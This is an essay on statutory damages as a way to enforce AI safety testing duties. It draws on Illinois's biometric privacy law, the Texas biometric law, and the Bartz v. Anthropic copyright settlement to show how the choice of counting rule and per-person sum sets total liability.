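An applicant who sues over a missing test still has to prove how much the wrong refusal cost them. The 1,000 people who lost $2,000 each could do that, but the other 39,000 have no loss to prove, although the vendor breached the same duty when it handled their files. If a statute fixes a sum for each applicant, nobody has to measure a loss, and a lawyer can estimate the value of the case by multiplying that sum by the number of applicants.

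Legislatures mostly fix damages by statute where losses are small, scattered or hard to prove. An author can seldom show how many sales were lost to one pirated copy. A company that stores someone's fingerprint without asking may never misuse it, but if a thief copies the file, the person can't change their fingerprint. The chatbot laws in California and Oregon, which set damages at $1,000 per violation, deal with distress that is just as hard to value in money.

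### The choices that set the total

Suppose a state law requires a vendor to pay each applicant $1,000 if a version without an accepted test report handles their application. With 40,000 applicants, the vendor owes $40 million. If the law counts a new violation for each month that version holds an applicant's file, the vendor owes $480 million for holding all the files for a year. The table shows how the total changes when the drafters change one rule at a time. The $5,000 rate for reckless violations comes from Illinois's law on biometric data, and the cap comes from the federal law on debt collectors.

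| Rule | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only wrongly refused applicants recover | 1,000 × $1,000 | $1 million |
| Every applicant recovers once | 40,000 × $1,000 | $40 million |
| Every applicant recovers once, reckless breach | 40,000 × $5,000 | $200 million |
| Every applicant recovers for each month | 40,000 × 12 × $1,000 | $480 million |
| Every applicant recovers for each month, reckless breach | 40,000 × 12 × $5,000 | $2.4 billion |
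| Class award capped at 1 percent of the firm's net worth | 1 percent × $3 million | $30,000 |

The benefits vendor has $3 million, so the four largest totals all have the same effect on it. Congress capped class awards against debt collectors at $500,000 or 1 percent of net worth, whichever is less, to keep small firms in business. The same formula would cap an award against the vendor at $30,000, a twentieth of what it saves by skipping its tests, so the breach would be profitable even if the vendor were certain to pay.

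A smaller sum per person would work better than $1,000. At $50 each, the 40,000 applicants could claim $2 million, which the vendor can pay, and the break-even probability would be 30 percent. A lawyer working for a third of the recovery could still earn $667,000. The right amount therefore depends on how many people one breach affects, which legislators often don't know when they write the figure into the law.

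A statute can also let judges award less than the fixed sum. This protects firms from absurdly large totals, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that the fixed sum was meant to remove.

### Illinois's biometric law

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008 after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt while holding a database of its customers' prints. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, which it may not sell.

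Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. A person who can prove a larger loss recovers that amount instead, and a winning plaintiff can recover lawyers' fees. The act exempts contractors working for a state agency or local government. An AI testing law that copied this clause would exempt the benefits vendor whenever it worked for a state.

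Hardly anyone used the act before 2015. Then two rulings by the Illinois Supreme Court changed the value of a case.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. The park argued that he had suffered no harm. The court held unanimously that losing control over one's biometric data is enough to make a person aggrieved, and reasoned that companies would have little incentive to comply if people had to wait for an injury before suing. This ruling caused the jump in yearly filings from 9 to 134. Most defendants were ordinary employers whose workers clocked in by fingerprint.

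*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) concerned a restaurant manager who had scanned her finger for years to open her pay records. The court ruled 4–3 that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 employees. The majority said that damages under the act appeared to be discretionary, and invited the legislature to change the rule if it disagreed with the result.

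The actual payments were far smaller. White Castle settled for $9.4 million, or about $990 per employee, almost exactly the damages for one negligent violation per person. In the first case under the act to reach a jury, the railway BNSF lost to 45,600 truck drivers who had scanned their fingers at its yards. The judge multiplied 45,600 by $5,000 and entered a judgment of $228 million. After *Cothron*, the judge ordered a new trial on damages because a jury could now award less, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

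In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. It did not specify whether the amendment applied to pending suits. SGR's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that federal district judges had all decided that the amendment did not apply to those suits. Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* reports that one judge said during the appeal argument that it seemed "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change".

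On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit reversed the district judges. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment governs pending cases because it changed only the remedy, not the company's duties. The plaintiff, Reginald Clay, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his potential recovery at $7.5 million if every scan counted separately. Under the amendment, he could recover at most $5,000 for those scans.

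As Hutchinson notes in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, the Seventh Circuit was predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and the prediction doesn't bind Illinois state courts. The prediction still reduces what companies could owe in hundreds of pending class actions, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs In On Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026). Plaintiffs still have good reason to sue, because an employer with 500 workers faces a claim of $500,000 to $2.5 million over a form that would have cost almost nothing.

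*HB4686*, a bill from the Illinois General Assembly's 2023–24 session, would have gone much further by limiting the fixed damages for serious violations to the person's actual loss. Someone with no provable loss would have recovered nothing, which would have undone *Rosenbach* without mentioning it. The bill did not become law.

### What companies did about it

Facebook's "Tag Suggestions" feature compared faces in new photos with stored templates of its users' faces. Users in Illinois sued in 2015. A judge certified a class that came to about 6.9 million people, so the fixed damages could have totaled between $6.9 billion and $34.5 billion. Facebook settled for $650 million in 2020, after the judge objected to an earlier deal for $550 million. The final settlement was less than a tenth of the lower damages figure and under 1 percent of the company's revenue that year. About 1.6 million people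 filed claims and received roughly $400 each.

In August 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld certification of the class. The next month Facebook announced that it would use face recognition only on users who opted in. The settlement required the company to turn the feature off for users who had not opted in and to delete class members' templates unless they consented. In November 2021 Facebook, which had just renamed itself Meta, shut the system down worldwide and deleted more than a billion templates.

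The company attributed the shutdown to general concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules. It also had other reasons, including a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 that required consent for new uses of face recognition. Regulators had persuaded Facebook to drop the feature in Europe in 2012, much faster and without a lawsuit. Still, no other American law threatened Facebook with billions of dollars over the feature while it was running, so the Illinois suit probably played a large part in ending it.

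Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the web and sold police and companies a search engine for faces. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in 2020 under the Illinois act, asking for a court order but no damages. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving access to its database to most private businesses and individuals across the country. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, but it continued to sell to police elsewhere.

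Clearview could not have paid $1,000 to each of the millions of people whose faces it had stored, so the separate suits for damages were settled for a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million on paper. A judge approved the settlement in 2025. Twenty-two states had objected that it put no new limits on Clearview's business. The existing limits came from the suit that asked for no damages, which is a good reason for a statute to let plaintiffs seek court orders as well as money.

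Other companies kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognizes faces, and Google's Nest cameras do not identify familiar visitors there as they do in other states. In 2022 Meta switched off some camera filters in Illinois and Texas, then restored them with a request for consent. When Meta began using face recognition against fake celebrity advertisements in 2024, it excluded both states at first.

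An app can ask its user for consent, as Meta's filters now do, but a doorbell camera can't collect a signature from every visitor, so the act works as a ban on that product. Some people in Illinois would see that as protection and others as a lost convenience. Losing the benefits system would be harder to accept, because if its vendor left the state over a $40 million risk, the agency would have to handle 40,000 applications without it.

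### The same duties in Texas

Texas has had a similar law since 2009. A company must tell people and get their consent before it captures their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, though the consent need not be in writing. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 2008 | April 2009 |
| Who may sue | Anyone whose rights the company violated | The attorney general |
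| Sum | $1,000 or $5,000, once per person since 2024 | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| First major suit | 2015 | February 2022 |
| Number of suits | Well over 1,000 | Very few |
| Payment by Facebook or Meta | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Who received it | Users who filed claims, and their lawyers | The state, and its outside lawyers |

Texas did not sue under its law for almost 13 years, including the whole period in which Facebook was making face templates of Texans. Its first suit, against Meta, came three months after the company announced that it would shut the system down. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in 2025, in a settlement that also covered location tracking and private browsing.

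Adjusted for Texas's much larger population, the two Facebook settlements are close, at about $45 per resident in Texas and $51 in Illinois. So one motivated official recovered roughly as much per resident as a class of private plaintiffs. But the Illinois suit was pending while Facebook was still deciding what to do with face recognition, whereas the Texas suit could only punish a practice that Facebook had already given up.

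The Texas law had some effect during those years. In 2018, before anyone had sued under it, Google left both Texas and Illinois out of an app feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. Its lawyers evidently considered the unenforced law a risk. Facebook did not show the same caution, and small employers in Texas had even less to fear.

The Texas attorney general also hired private law firms to help sue Meta. A state with a tiny enforcement budget could do the same. Its officials would still choose which cases to bring, but would not need a large staff.

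### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment by an AI developer so far came from enforcing copyright law rather than safety requirements, but it is the best illustration of how fixed damages affect a frontier developer.

In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The Copyright Act lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages instead of proving a loss. A court can award $750 to $30,000 per work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was breaking the law. Ten copies of one book count as one work. To qualify, the owner must normally have registered the book before the infringement or within three months of publication.

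In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites (AP, 2026). This left only the dispute over the downloads. If the three authors had owned ten qualifying books between them, the maximum award would have been only $1.5 million.

#### How the class changed the case

In July 2025 Alsup let the authors represent everyone whose registered books Anthropic had taken from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The company had downloaded more than seven million files. After lawyers removed duplicates and works without a timely registration, 482,460 works remained.

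| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200, innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750, ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, willful maximum | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, with a trial due in December. It settled for $1.5 billion in late August, about six weeks after certification and before the appeals court had responded. That sum equals the expected loss from a 2.1 percent chance of the maximum award. A jury might well have chosen a figure near the minimum, but Anthropic couldn't have survived one near the maximum, and the judge had already rejected its main defense for the downloads. Anthropic was in a far better position than the benefits vendor because investors had just put $13 billion into the company, so it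 could pay the settlement and stay in business.

Few of these owners would have sued alone over one book, and many of them didn't know that Anthropic had their work.

#### The final terms

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the deal on July 20, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms:

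- Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest and gets none of it back, however few owners file claims.
- It destroys the original pirated files and any copies made from them, apart from what the law obliges it to preserve.
- The owners give up claims over past downloading and copying, but keep any claim over what Anthropic's models produce and over its conduct from August 25, 2025.
- The owners of each work share one payment, under a default split or their publishing contract.

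Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by mid-April, a very high rate for a class action, and owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out in time. The class lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million. That is a generous 3.75 times the value of their hours at their usual rates, but far below the third of the recovery that lawyers often take in smaller cases.

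Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors considered about $3,100 a title small compensation for the threat that generative AI poses to them. Martínez-Olguín rejected similar objections because the class could have lost at trial or on appeal and received nothing.

Anthropic agreed to pay in four installments, the last for $450 million. The settlement's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled the first payments to owners for the week of November 23, 2026, at about 70 percent of each award. Authors began receiving $2,203.56 per work that week, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*. For a traditionally published book, the default split gives the author half. The last installment was originally due in September 2027, but Faisal reports that Anthropic's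 stock market listing on November 19 moved the deadline up to about December 19. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI copyright suits, estimates in *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) that this installment will add about $930 per work.

#### How developers get their data now

Anthropic had changed its methods before anyone sued. According to Alsup's 2025 ruling, its chief executive had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. By early 2024 the company had hired a former Google Books executive, and it then bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that this was legal. Anthropic also told the court that no commercial model it had released was trained on the two pirate libraries.

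The case is therefore better evidence of the effect of price than of a change in Anthropic's values. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, seven million would have cost $140 million, which is less than the expected cost of downloading them if the chance of a $1.5 billion payment was above about 9 percent. Anthropic's managers might have thought the chance was much lower when the company began downloading in 2021, but few managers would think so now.

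Licensing grew before and after the settlement. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp a reported $250 million or more over five years, and HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 each, half of a $5,000 fee, to let Microsoft train on a book for three years. In late 2025 two large record companies settled with AI music start-ups they had sued for up to $150,000 per song, and agreed to license music to them. The threat of statutory damages must have strengthened the owners' bargaining position, though developers also wanted reliable access and good relations with publishers.

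For books, the case may even have reduced the need for licenses, because Alsup's ruling let a developer train on any copy it had bought. The ruling isn't binding on other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Faisal reports that in the week the payments began, another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

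### Ruinous totals and trivial suits

Defendants object that multiplying statutory damages produces totals nobody intended. Illinois legislators in 2008 surely did not intend a hamburger chain to owe $17 billion for its pay records. A company facing such a total may settle a case it could win, because a single loss would end the business. Anthropic made this argument to the Ninth Circuit, and it has some merit, since by settling the company gave up the chance of a ruling on whether the class was proper.

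The best reply is that drafters can choose a better rule for counting. The Illinois amendment divided Clay's largest possible claim by 1,500 and left the duty to get consent unchanged. A legislature can prevent most of the problem by allowing one recovery per person and setting an amount that suits the likely number of people. Discretion over damages can deal with the rest, as it did for BNSF.

Critics also say that fixed sums reward suits over technicalities. They argue that workers who pressed a finger to a time clock every morning knew a machine was reading it, and that their employers had only failed to give them a form. But the form had to say how long the company would keep the print, which the workers could not see for themselves. Employers could have avoided the suits cheaply by providing the form. The objection is stronger where compliance is expensive or the duty is vague, and many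 AI duties are both.

The Constitution limits how large statutory damages can be. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a passenger 66 cents, holding that a statutory sum violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". Courts have since upheld $222,000 against a woman who shared 24 songs online. These cases involved one plaintiff or a few. A harder question is whether a sum that is reasonable for one plaintiff can become unreasonable when multiplied across many.

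The Ninth Circuit decided in 2022 that total statutory damages can violate due process even when the amount for each violation is lawful. A jury had found that the marketing company ViSalus made 1.85 million illegal robocalls, and at the statutory minimum of $500 a call the judgment was $925 million. The appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether that total was so disproportionate that it was unconstitutional. The judge in the Facebook case had raised the same risk a year earlier, in a passage that Martínez-Olguín quoted: "a multi-billion dollar verdict could create its own major risk for the class". Plaintiffs with a huge theoretical claim therefore have reasons to settle too, and the maximum totals in the tables are closer to bargaining positions than to likely awards.

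One reply to the due process argument is that a total can also be disproportionately low. Facebook paid about $94 for each person in the class, and a firm that wrongs millions of people shouldn't owe less per person merely because they are many. This reply works for a company that can pay, but cutting the benefits vendor's damages from $40 million to $2 million would barely reduce deterrence.

### Fixed sums for AI safety duties

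Copyright law sets statutory damages per registered work, and the Illinois act sets them per person. Some AI duties also have a natural unit for damages. The benefits applicants, for example, can be counted from the decision records, which name each of them.

For a frontier developer, the obvious unit would be the user. Suppose a statute fixed damages at $10 for each American user of a model released without a required test. With 100 million users, the total would be $1 billion. Against the $42 million cost of a month's delay, the break-even probability would be 4.2 percent. Most users would have no injury, so they would have to sue in a state court that allows suits without one.

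The number of users is a poor measure of a model's danger. A specialized biology model with 2,000 users might be far more useful to someone making a weapon than a popular chatbot, yet at $10 per user its developer would owe only $20,000. The statute could set a minimum total for each release, say $50 million, and let a court divide it among the users or pay it into a fund for safety testing. When the minimum applies, the sum no longer depends on the number of users, and a civil penalty that an attorney general collects would do the same job with less argument over who should share the money.
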